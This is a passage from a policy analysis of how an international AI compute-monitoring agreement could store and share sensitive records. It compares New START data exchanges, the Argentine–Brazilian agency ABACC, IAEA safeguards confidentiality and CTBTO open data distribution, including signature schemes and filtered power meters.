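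People could read six messages a day, but the workload log in the earlier example would produce 24,000 entries a day, so only software could check it.

### Suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Teasdale, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes Russia's halt to data transfers as an attempt to coerce Washington into ending aid to Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its six-monthly update, notifications about the status and location of its forces, and missile telemetry, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The United States later published its totals anyway. Russia said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. The duty to exchange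 data under New START ended when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

This history shows that withholding data is a weak way to enforce an exchange. When one side stops sending data, the obvious penalty is to stop sending data in return, which leaves both sides knowing less. Withholding also can't take back data already delivered. Russia still has twelve years of American databases, and the silo locations in them remain accurate.

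The 1988 agreement suggests a partial remedy. Because the duty to announce launches was in a separate document, it could outlast New START. A compute agreement could put its least sensitive exchanges, such as notice of very large training runs, in a separate instrument with its own withdrawal terms.

### ABACC: an agency that two former rivals own together

Argentina and Brazil found a way to share nuclear records without sending them to each other's governments. In the 1980s, both had uranium enrichment programs outside international safeguards, and each had reason to wonder whether the other was working toward a bomb. On July 18, 1991, they signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to set up a common accounting system for all nuclear material in the two countries. Marzo (2021) describes the agreement as the founding milestone of the Brazilian–Argentine Agency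 for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro, has a governing commission with two members each from Brazil and Argentina. The commission's duties include appointing inspectors and evaluating their findings, according to NTI. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's sites. Both countries therefore have nationals inside the agency that stores their records. Neither government can secretly edit the shared accounts, but the arrangement does not keep either country's information from the other's citizens.

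The IAEA joined through a four-party agreement signed in December 1991. The two states send their accounting reports to ABACC, which passes them to the IAEA, and the IAEA keeps its copy under its own confidentiality rules. According to slides by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, the two agencies coordinate to avoid duplicating work but reach their conclusions independently. Other countries can therefore rely on the IAEA's judgment if they suspect the two states are being lenient with each other.

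That suspicion persists. The Additional Protocol, a later, optional agreement, gives IAEA inspectors rights to more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. The Arms Control Association recounts that some defenders of the ABACC system argue that mutual inspections already provide enough assurance. The common accounting system has the narrower task of checking that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Joint custody also did not make Brazil willing to share its technology. In 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it had to protect trade secrets.

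ABACC has lasted 35 years, much longer than New START's exchange, but Argentina and Brazil had largely ended their rivalry before they founded it. Their presidents had begun visiting each other's enrichment plants in 1987, and neither country had nuclear weapons. ABACC is therefore good evidence that a joint agency can make an existing reconciliation last, but weak evidence that the United States and China could run one while each regards the other as its main military competitor.

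### Whether direct exchange suits compute records

Direct exchange has one clear security advantage over a neutral archive because it has no intermediary to bribe, infiltrate or hack. It is also faster. An intermediary that took two days to process an alert would use up about half the time the forbidden run in the earlier example needed.

Identical rules do not always expose both sides equally, which weakens supporters' argument that both governments have a reason to behave because each holds the other's secrets. Suppose one country's data centers appear in public permits and company filings while the other's mostly do not. If the two exchange full lists of coordinates, the more secretive country gives away far more that its rival did not already know. Exchanging workload logs would also be unequal if one country's training methods were ahead.

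The main objection is about who would receive the records. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety talks, including the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service) and the armed forces, and finds that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of advanced AI risks. American records sent to China might therefore have no obvious civilian destination. China has similar grounds for concern. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that former US officials valued AI safety talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can reasonably assume that these former officials would expect to learn more from data than from talks.

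Direct exchange also leaves out every other country. Governments with large data centers or fears about AI would have to trust two governments that might prefer to overlook each other's violations. When New START began, a US official told the Federation of American Scientists that only "very general numbers" might become public, if anything did.

Direct exchange looks workable for short declarations but poorly suited to workload logs. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, describes an arrangement that fits New START's method, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and undeclared runs would be forbidden. Each declaration could be a few lines long. According to the article, the arrangement depends on both governments wanting to avoid surprises, and a state might prefer secrecy if it expected a lead in AI to be decisive.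 Checking that no undeclared run took place would still require more sensitive records, which could be sent by a different route.

Exact coordinates are harder to classify. The nuclear powers exchanged them because satellites had already found the silos. The same reasoning applies to the largest data centers but not to smaller ones that satellites may miss.

### What the US–China talks have covered

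The American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, and that export controls on chips stayed off the agenda. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel that month. In their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but do not commit to exchanging data about chips or computing.

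In November Bessent added that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. In China's account of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. The account does not mention monitoring data. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

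An incident channel is a modest start, because each government decides what to report. The nuclear centers began similarly. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in September 1987 to reduce the risk of accidental war, and within months assigned them to carry notifications under a new missile treaty. The AI channel could take on treaty data later if the two governments agreed on what to send.

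Researchers from both countries have begun to work on that question. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, examines how to turn policy goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. The researchers discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing. Deciding on the claim first would help limit the data exchanged. If a state claims only that it has no more than a certain number of chips, its rival needs an inventory, which has a close precedent in New START's databases. Checking that none of those chips took part in a forbidden training run requires evidence from workload logs, which is more revealing than anything New START required the two countries to send each other.

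## The IAEA model: one body holds the records in confidence

Under the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), each state reports its nuclear material to the agency in Vienna rather than to rival states. The agency adds its own measurements, seals and camera footage, keeps nearly all of this information confidential, and tells other governments its conclusions. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Few other neutral bodies hold sensitive records from so many governments. The drawback is that a suspicious rival must accept the agency's judgment without seeing most of the evidence.

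### From a camera in the plant to Vienna

Suppose the IAEA installs a camera in a storage hall to check that nobody has removed spent fuel. The images pass through six stages before the public learns anything.

| Stage | Form of the record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture in the plant | Signed and encrypted images | The IAEA, plus the national or regional authority if they share the camera |
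| Transmission | The same images inside an encrypted connection | Nobody along the route |
| Review | Decrypted images | IAEA staff who need them for their work |
| Evaluation of the state | Findings from images, declarations, samples and other sources | The IAEA group assigned to that state, and its reviewers |
| Report to the Board of Governors | Findings and unresolved problems, state by state | The 35 governments on the Board, at least |
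| Publication | A short conclusion for each group of states | Everyone |

An IAEA camera sits in a building that the inspected state controls, so it signs and encrypts each image before the image leaves the housing. The signature matters more than the encryption because it lets inspectors detect a substituted image. Encryption only keeps the footage from outsiders, since the operator already knows what happens in front of the lens.

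Some cameras send their pictures to a separate recorder along a cable, and the agency checks whether an intruder has cut into the cable by sending signals down it and looking for changes in the echo. According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a US support program finished studying the weaknesses of this method in 2020, but the agency had not yet received the results when it wrote its plan. For a time, the United States probably knew more than the IAEA about how to defeat equipment used to monitor other states. Under a compute treaty, both sides would want to study the instruments on equal terms.

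If a plant has a remote link, the images travel through an encrypted tunnel to Vienna or a regional office. Otherwise they stay in the plant until an inspector collects them. A remote link gives the agency early warning of failing equipment, spares inspectors the trip, and limits the kind of leverage Iran had over footage stored on its soil. A state can still cut the link, but the agency would notice at once.

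Remote links proved useful when inspectors could not travel. During the Covid-19 pandemic, every remotely monitored facility kept sending data to headquarters. In Ukraine, the IAEA relies on unattended monitoring and remote transmission at the central spent fuel store on the Chornobyl site. The agency reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems worked more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025.

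The system is small by the standards of the computing industry. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its cameras and sensors produce about a million pieces of encrypted data, which would be a modest load for a single data center.

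States send their own declarations by a different route, the State Declarations Portal, which Murray, Mock and colleagues describe in *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel*. An official logs in to the website with a PIN and a code that changes every 60 seconds. Before uploading a file, the official signs it with a private key and encrypts it with the IAEA's public key. The file stays encrypted on every server along the way, and the agency decrypts it only inside its internal safeguards network. The state's name, the sender's identity, the date and a description travel separately from the encrypted file. By June 2025, 127 states had joined the portal.

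In this arrangement, the IAEA alone holds the key. Encryption protects the state's data from eavesdroppers, but not from the agency's staff or an intruder on its internal network.

### Evaluation and the report to the Board

The IAEA has now authorized a deep-learning tool to help review images at seven facilities in Canada, where it greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on footage. Findings from the review then go to a state evaluation group, a team of IAEA specialists assigned to one country. The group compares the state's declarations with inspection results, remote readings, commercial satellite images, trade data and published sources. Its members see more of a country's nuclear program than almost any other outsider, so a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to try to recruit them.

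The agency sends physical samples to a network of 26 laboratories as well as its own, including some in the United States, Russia and China. It labels the samples with codes so that a laboratory does not know which country a sample came from. Coded labels work for dust samples but would not work for AI workloads, because a developer's code and model weights could identify the developer to any specialist who examined them.

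Each year the agency's secretariat gives the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) includes tables of inspection activity and estimated costs for individual states, but the secretariat asked the Board to publish only the opening statement and its background. In that statement, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 70 states. For another 59 with the same agreements, it drew that conclusion only for the material they had declared, because it was still checking for undeclared activities. The corresponding figures for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The statement thus summarizes a year of images, samples and accounts for each country by placing the country in one of a few groups.

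Governments learn much more about a country that the agency cannot clear. The Board asked for a report on Iran's centrifuge inventories and the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of its uranium, according to an IAEA (2026) report that the Board released that March. Confidential reports also sometimes leak. Reuters saw one on November 13, 2026, the day the agency issued it, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The leaked report said that Iran had not let inspectors visit an enrichment plant or see its design plans.

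Some disclosure is unavoidable, since the Board cannot act on a violation it doesn't know about. But an accused state loses much of its confidentiality when its relations with other Board members are worst. A compute treaty could limit this loss by specifying in advance what such a report contains. For example, the Board might learn the estimated size of a forbidden training run and the number of chips it used, but not the code or the customers' data.

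### The secrecy rules

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids staff to take instructions from any outside source, including their own governments. It also forbids them to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules were stricter on disclosure, allowing staff to share such information only with the Director General and colleagues the Director General had authorized.

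Most states have a safeguards agreement modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 bars the agency as a whole from publishing what it learns or passing it to "any State, organization or person". The main exception lets the agency give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards, but only as far as the agency's work requires. Publishing even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards requires a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned.

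Paragraph 8 allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can have inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna, as long as it keeps the documents available for further examination. Cankaya's evaluation room follows the same principle, but uses the two governments' computers to read the records. Paragraph 8 relies on human inspectors, and the agency cannot stop them from remembering a drawing they have seen.

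The state can at least influence who that person is. Under paragraph 9, the agency needs the state's consent before assigning an inspector and must propose someone else if the state objects. A government can use this rule to keep out a rival's citizens. It can also weaken inspections, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to the country. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

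The Additional Protocol, whose model text (INFCIRC/540) dates from 1997, paired its wider access with new protections. At a Board meeting in June 1996, while states were still working on the draft, the chairman called for a balance between the agency's need for information and states' legitimate interests, the IAEA recorded. Three articles in the final text bear on custody:

- Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access", in which it takes agreed steps to protect secrets during a visit. It might cover equipment or turn off a screen, for example.
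- Article 14 obliges the state to permit and protect the agency's communications, including automatic transmission from cameras and sensors. The agency may use satellite links and must take account of commercially sensitive information. Either side can ask to settle the technical details in a separate document.
- Article 15 requires a strict confidentiality regime that the Board approves and reviews from time to time. It must cover the handling of information, staff employment conditions, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches.

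Governments seem to accept the transmission rules more readily than the wider access. India agreed to only a few parts of the model text, but these included the communications provisions, according to the IAEA (2009).

### Protection inside the agency

Under the regime that the Board approved in 1997, the safeguards department classifies its information and gives staff access only to what they need to know. Its general network has strong defenses but connects to the internet, so the department keeps more highly classified information on a second network with the same defenses and no internet connection. The department trains staff in security and regularly tests how well the training has worked. It also manages its information security separately from the rest of the IAEA.

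After an incident, the department opens a report and looks for the root cause to prevent a repeat. It has also become better at detecting intrusions on the internet-facing network. These measures help repair the system but do little for the state whose information has leaked. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee, but it cannot recover a copied file, and the safeguards agreements set no compensation for the loss of a trade secret. This response would be inadequate for a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model.

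The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) sets out plans for a "data lake", a secure platform that would combine data from many sources and support AI tools. Staff access would depend on role. Analysts could more easily notice a mismatch between, say, a trade record and a satellite image, but an intruder who obtained an administrator's account could also reach more data. A custodian of compute records would face the same choice about how much to combine. It could reasonably store chip inventories with satellite images and keep workload data separate.

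Backups involve a similar tradeoff because they protect records from fire or a cyberattack but give the agency more copies to guard. The agency has set up a disaster recovery site for its Tokyo office at the United Nations University and has practiced restoring data at its premises in Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

### Intelligence from member states

Paragraph 5 prevents the agency from handing one state's files to another, but governments can send information to the agency. Under Article VIII of the Statute, which Murray and colleagues quote, each member should provide any information it judges would help the agency. That wording is broad enough to cover satellite photographs, intercepted messages and stolen documents.

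A government that sends a tip has no right to see the resulting file. But if it sits on the Board, it may later read that inspectors asked to visit a certain building and what happened. Its intelligence service can therefore use a tip to test a suspicion. The service learns less than it would from the raw records, but it still learns something it could not easily have found out alone.

Critics object that this practice lets intelligence services steer inspections. A well-equipped service can supply far more tips than a poor one, so inspectors may spend their time on the countries that the United States and its allies worry about. A service could also invent a tip to get inspectors into a military site. The accused state may not be able to answer properly, because the service that supplied the evidence often refuses to let the agency share it. In 2008, during its investigation of alleged nuclear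 weapons work in Iran, the IAEA reported that it had seen some of the relevant documents but could not give them to Iran because it did not possess them.

The agency replies that it tests what governments send. The best-known case began in February 2003, when the United States gave the IAEA copies of documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and on March 7 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. In its 2011 report on Iran, the agency said more than ten member states had supplied information, which it had checked against its own findings before judging it credible overall.

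The Niger case shows that the agency will contradict its most powerful member, but doing so did not stop the United States from invading Iraq less than two weeks later. The agency could carry out the test only because it could obtain genuine letters for comparison. Commercial satellite images now give it another independent check, though they cannot settle a claim about what happened inside a building. Xinhua reported that the agency acquired more than 2,800 of these images in 2025.

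A compute custodian could test some tips more rigorously if states had committed to their records. Suppose a government gives the custodian what it says is a stolen workload log from a rival's data center. The custodian could ask the accused state to open the matching entries in its hash tree. If the entries differ from the supposed log, either the log is a forgery or the state committed to false records. Rerunning the workload on trusted hardware could help show which. The accused state would not need to see the stolen copy, so the accusing government could protect its source.

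### The model applied to compute records

Chip inventories fit the IAEA's methods best. A state would declare its chips, inspectors would count a sample, and the custodian would compare the results with production and trade records, much as the agency does with nuclear material. The Board would need only totals and any discrepancies. The chips' exact coordinates could stay on the isolated network, so that a rival's planners could not use the annual report to choose targets. The state would still have to trust the custodian to protect the coordinates.

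Power readings suit remote transmission if the instrument is coarse. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second produces about 315 million a year, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a central archive could easily hold the output of every large data center in the world. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around one chip's cables takes a million times as many readings, or about 1.3 petabytes per chip per year. A computer would have to analyze those readings on site and send only the result, which would also protect the secrets in the readings.

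A custodian would find it harder to review the data quickly than to store it. When IAEA analysts estimate how quickly a state could build a weapon, they class anything up to two years as "near term". The forbidden training run in the earlier example takes only 100 hours on 10,000 chips, so a custodian that reviewed its readings once a month could learn of the run weeks after it had ended. The IAEA is developing a system that reviews data in near real time for Finland's underground spent fuel repository and two facilities in Japan. Compute monitoring would need a similar system from the start.

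Inspection records are the closest match, because a seal on a server rack or a camera in a machine hall poses much the same problem as one in a nuclear plant. The inspected state could ask for managed access to keep a proprietary cooling system or a security desk out of view. Software could also discard images in which nothing relevant moved, so fewer pictures of guards and technicians would reach the archive.

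Workload logs are the hardest records to manage under this model. The IAEA registered 23,682 official communications from its member states in 2020, according to Murray and colleagues, about as many entries as the log in the earlier example would gain in a day. Software could read the entries, but checking even a sample means handling the code and data behind them.

Examining those files on the state's premises would keep them out of the custodian's archive, as it does for sensitive plant designs. But the layout of a nuclear plant may stay the same for decades, so inspectors can study the plans and come back when the operator modifies something. AI developers revise their training methods month by month, so inspectors would need to return constantly, and each visit could teach them something a competitor would pay for. An inspector who understands the code could also get a job at another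 AI company, and no secrecy duty can make that person forget it. It therefore seems acceptable for people to read building plans and wiring diagrams on site, but for workloads the custodian should use computers that release only an agreed verdict.

The IAEA's experience also comes mostly from countries other than those that matter most for an AI treaty. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all have nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements. The IAEA applies these safeguards to selected facilities, and the five states can withdraw material from them. In 2021, for example, the United States asked the agency to consider safeguards on plutonium that the country plans to bury. The United States no longer wants that plutonium, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover the data centers it values most.

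Even the compulsory agreements protect military secrets. A non-nuclear-weapon state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine propulsion. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, its arrangement with the agency may not involve classified knowledge of that activity. A similar exemption for AI would be dangerous because the same chips can switch between military and commercial work within a day, and a state could hide a forbidden training run by calling the whole cluster military. Without the exemption, the United States and China would have to let the custodian verify computing that their armed forces use. Neither country has ever allowed the IAEA to verify its nuclear weapons program.

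## The CTBTO model: every member state receives the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) handles its records in almost the opposite way to the IAEA. It collects readings from more than 300 monitoring stations and gives every member state equal access to all of them. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses these readings as its example of data that an international body shares only with its members. Member states that doubt the organization's analysis can repeat it, so they have to take much less on trust than governments reading an IAEA report, but their intelligence services can also read the data.

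The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) requires 44 named states to ratify it first, including the United States, China, Russia, India and North Korea, so any one of the 44 can block it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the treaty was not on track to enter into force. The monitoring system runs provisionally under a secretariat that began preparing it in 1997. States that have signed already receive the data, but none can yet demand an on-site inspection.

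### From the station to national data centers

A typical signal begins at a seismic station, which measures ground movement at least 40 times a second. The station timestamps the readings, signs them with its private key and sends them to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The host state owns and operates the station, but the CTBTO's secretariat supervises it and may check the equipment. According to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, at least 98% of the readings must reach Vienna, and 97% must arrive within five minutes. If the link fails, the station stores its readings and later sends the newest first.

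The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations that transmit continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that send data when the CTBTO in Vienna requests it. Other stations detect sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere. Another 80 radionuclide stations draw air through a filter and identify radioactive particles by the gamma rays they emit. Only radionuclide readings can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, and they arrive last because the wind has to carry the particles to a station.

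The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page sets out when members receive each analysis.

| Time | What members receive |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the event | An automatic list of events from primary seismic and ocean stations |
| 4 hours | A second list that adds auxiliary seismic and atmospheric data |
| 6 hours | A third list that adds late data |
| Within 2 days | A bulletin that analysts have reviewed |
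| About 3 days after a station collects an air sample | A reviewed report on any radioactive particles |

Members can also get the raw readings without waiting for these products. Each government nominates its own authorized users, and many have set up a national data center, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. More than 30 gigabytes a day pass between the stations, Vienna and the members, far more than coarse power meters at 1,000 data centers would produce.

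### Governments decide what the data mean

The International Data Centre in Vienna reports the time, place, depth and size of an event. It also screens out events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes, and shows numerically how well each event fits the screening criteria. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* leaves final judgment on the nature of any event to the member states, and the Centre does not decide whether a state has broken the treaty. A government can have the Centre apply that government's own screening criteria and can ask for the techniques behind the standard analysis.

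If the treaty enters into force, a government that suspects a test could ask the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, for an inspection. At least 30 members would have to vote in favor. The Council would then review the inspectors' report and consider whether a violation had occurred. The final decision would therefore still be political, but all the governments involved would have seen the same evidence.

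Member states that receive the same data can still disagree about what it shows. In 2010 some scientists used radionuclide data to argue that North Korea had tested ways of boosting its bombs with fusion, and other nuclear scientists disagreed, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). A state accused of breaking an AI treaty could likewise find a friendly government to interpret the data differently. With an IAEA-style custodian, the accused state would at least face a single official finding.

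Governments also differ in their ability to use what they receive. The CTBTO's National Data Centres-for-All Initiative, which began in 2022, installs equipment and trains analysts in countries that lack them. Compute data would probably be harder for many members to interpret, because few governments employ people who can recognize a disguised training run in a power trace. Most would have to rely on the custodian's analysis or on an ally's.

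### Signatures without secrecy

Long before the CTBTO existed, designers of test-ban monitoring had to satisfy two governments that each expected the other to cheat. Suppose one country, the monitor, places a seismometer in another, the host. The monitor fears the host will replace the record of a nuclear test with ordinary ground noise. The host fears the instrument is sending out more than seismic readings. If the instrument encrypts its output with a key the host doesn't have, the host can't substitute a false record, but it also can't check what the instrument is sending out of its territory. If the instrument sends unencrypted readings, the host can check them, but it can also forge them.

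Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described a solution to this problem in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). His method authenticates the data without keeping it secret. The instrument sends its readings unencrypted, followed by a tag computed from the readings and a secret key. The host can read the whole message but can't produce a valid tag for a false reading.

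If the monitor checks the data's authentication tags with the same secret key that creates them, the system protects the monitor but not the host. The monitor could forge evidence of a nuclear test and accuse the host, and a third country would have no way to tell which of the two was lying. A digital signature is better because the public key that checks a signature cannot create one. Even so, whoever installed the private key may have kept a copy, which they could use to forge data.

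Simmons therefore combined two or more authentication channels, each from a different party. Each party has to trust only the channel it supplied. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties collude, so third countries can rely on the readings too.

The CTBTO's arrangement requires more trust in the organization. Coyne and colleagues explain that a station's private key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware, which reports any attempt to interfere with it, and that the CTBTO runs the system that issues the keys. Because every recipient can check the signatures, the staff in Vienna cannot alter readings in transit without being detected. But members have to trust the CTBTO to manage the keys properly. The United States and China would have good reason to prefer Simmons's version for compute. A power meter could contain one signing unit from each government and a third from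 the custodian, and a reading would be valid only with all three signatures.

Signatures also have two limits for such a meter. Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same reading, so a hostile device could send a hidden message through which one it sends. The treaty should require a scheme that allows only one valid signature per reading. The second limit is harder to remove, because a signature protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. Simmons assumed a sound measuring system and dealt only with manipulation of its data. If an operator powered half its chips through a cable that bypassed the meter, the meter would send correctly signed readings that were far too low.

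### Limits on who sees what

The CTBTO shares its data only with member states. The treaty requires them to keep confidential any information they receive in confidence and to use it only in connection with their treaty rights and duties, but it is hard to check whether an intelligence service complies.

Scientists outside the system can get data under contract. According to the CTBTO's *vDec* page, their organization must propose a specific project and sign a confidentiality agreement. It may name up to three people to request data and must state their nationalities. It receives only the data the study needs. Researchers can publish their findings but may not publish the raw readings or pass the data on.

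On-site inspections have tighter limits because inspectors may come across military secrets unrelated to testing. Under the rules in CTBTO (2022), a team has at most 40 members except during drilling, and none may be a national of the inspected state or the state that requested the inspection. The requesting state may propose an observer, who can contact that state's embassy throughout the visit, but the inspected state can refuse the observer. The inspected state can also examine every photograph and keep those that show sensitive sites with no bearing on the inspection.

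The inspected state sees the draft report first and has 48 hours to identify information that it thinks should stay inside the secretariat. The final report then goes to every member. The inspectors would already know any secret removed from the draft, so the rules allow the inspected state to restrict the measurements themselves, so that an instrument shows only whether relevant types of radiation are present.

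Such an instrument is difficult to design because it has to measure more than it reveals. A gamma ray of about 186 kiloelectronvolts may come from naturally occurring radium or from uranium-235, so an analyst checks for the other gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, at about 144 and 163 kiloelectronvolts. Kreek, Buckley and Wild, in *Initial Recommendations for Restricting Gamma-Ray Spectrometry Measurements of Radionuclides for On-Site Inspections*, therefore favored analyzing the whole spectrum inside the instrument and reporting only the agreed results. Recording just a few narrow bands would hide more but lead to more mistakes.

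Idaho National Laboratory built an instrument of this kind, Osiris. *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019) explains that it analyzes the full spectrum but displays the amounts of only 17 radioactive isotopes that matter for detecting a nuclear test. It also shows three natural isotopes, so that inspectors can tell it is working when there is nothing to find. The display updates every ten seconds. Osiris encrypts the full spectrum before saving it, and the spectrometer erases its own copy when someone unplugs the cable to the computer. The CTBTO tried Osiris during a large inspection exercise in Jordan in 2014.

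A filtered power meter could work similarly. It would analyze detailed current readings inside a sealed case and show only whether they matched training, inference or non-AI work. Both governments would have to examine the hardware and software beforehand, so that the inspected state knows no other information can get out and the verifying state knows the result is genuine.

### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

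A host state can switch off its station even if it cannot forge the station's data. On August 8, 2019, an explosion during a missile test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, released radioactive material. The CTBTO announced on August 10 that four international stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

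That same day, the two nearest Russian radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. The Fiji Times reported that a CTBTO simulation showed the radioactive plume reaching Dubna on August 10 and Kirov on August 11. Two stations farther east, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped transmitting on August 13, according to the University of Vienna (2019). DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* lists a fifth station, Peledui.

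Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". The Foreign Ministry then argued that Russia had no obligation to share the data. Peledui and Bilibino were transmitting again by August 20, as RFE/RL reported, but Dubna and Kirov were still offline when Meduza published its article the next day. By then they had been off for 11 days, although the technical requirements allow a radionuclide station at most seven days of continuous downtime.

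*Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019) cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. The calculation does not rule out a single network fault that affected all five. But Meduza reported that two Russian stations away from the plume, in Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, kept working. This is easier to explain if someone chose which stations to turn off.

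Russia had already admitted an explosion and a release of radiation, so it was probably protecting the design of the device. US officials believed that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had exploded. The mixture of isotopes in the air could have supported or refuted that and perhaps revealed how the engine worked. Russia's weather service later listed four isotopes from the nearby city of Severodvinsk, which confirmed nuclear fission but, as Pollack notes, revealed little else. Russia's stations were meant to detect nuclear tests, yet their data could have exposed a weapon that the treaty does not cover. A government might likewise switch off a compute monitor to hide a lawful military project rather than a forbidden training run.

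The shutdown could not cut off all of the network's data. The four stations had already registered the explosion, and Meduza identified stations in Mongolia and northern China as the best placed outside Russia to sample the plume. The CTBTO did not publish their readings, but its members were entitled to them. Members could also see that the Russian data were missing, and the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, discussed the gap publicly.

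Compute monitoring would have much weaker backup than nuclear test monitoring. Seismic waves and radioactive particles cross borders, so stations in other countries can detect a test, but a station in Mongolia cannot measure how hard the chips in a Russian data center are working. A second meter at the local electrical substation would help if the first one broke, but the same government could switch off both.

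### Compute records that every member could receive

Any confidential archive invites the suspicion that the custodian's staff are passing files to a favored government. Equal distribution would remove that suspicion because every member would already have the files. Members could also check the signatures themselves, and any government with competent analysts could expose a custodian that ignored a violation.

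The cost rises with the number of members. Suppose that each member has a 1% chance per year of letting a particular record leak to outsiders, and that these leaks are independent. With two members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2%. With 180 members, roughly as many as have signed the test-ban treaty, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%

The chance of a leak is unknown and surely differs between governments, but a record should go to 180 governments only if the inspected state could survive its publication. Even without a leak, the inspected state's main rival would receive the record on the first day.

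Every member state could probably receive national chip totals, which give a rival a rough measure of a country's capacity but not the location of any building. Members could also see whether each electronic seal was intact, open or not responding. The seals' signed messages would use a random number in place of the site's name, and the custodian could keep the list linking numbers to sites. Salted commitments to workload logs are also suitable for every member, since they reveal almost nothing about the logs, and it would be pointless to deny what a state had committed to when every member held a copy.

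Exact coordinates are less suitable to share with every member state, because a full list would reveal the locations of the smaller data centers to every government and, if it leaked, perhaps to armed groups.

Power readings are harder to share. Raw readings would let members do their own analysis, which is the main attraction of the CTBTO model, but they would also reveal training schedules and idle capacity to every rival. A filtered meter that reported only suspected training would protect this information, but members could no longer do their own analysis. They would also see every false alarm. If 100 honest sites with no training under way were each tested once a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of one false accusation a day. One possible compromise is to send every member the filtered result immediately and the coarse raw readings six months later. Members could then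 check whether the filter had worked, and the readings would have lost most of their military value. Developers might still object, because competitors could learn how long their training runs lasted.

Workload logs should not go to every member state. Distributing them would expose companies' secrets. It would also defeat part of the treaty's purpose, because a state that had never trained an advanced model could run any model weights in the logs it received.

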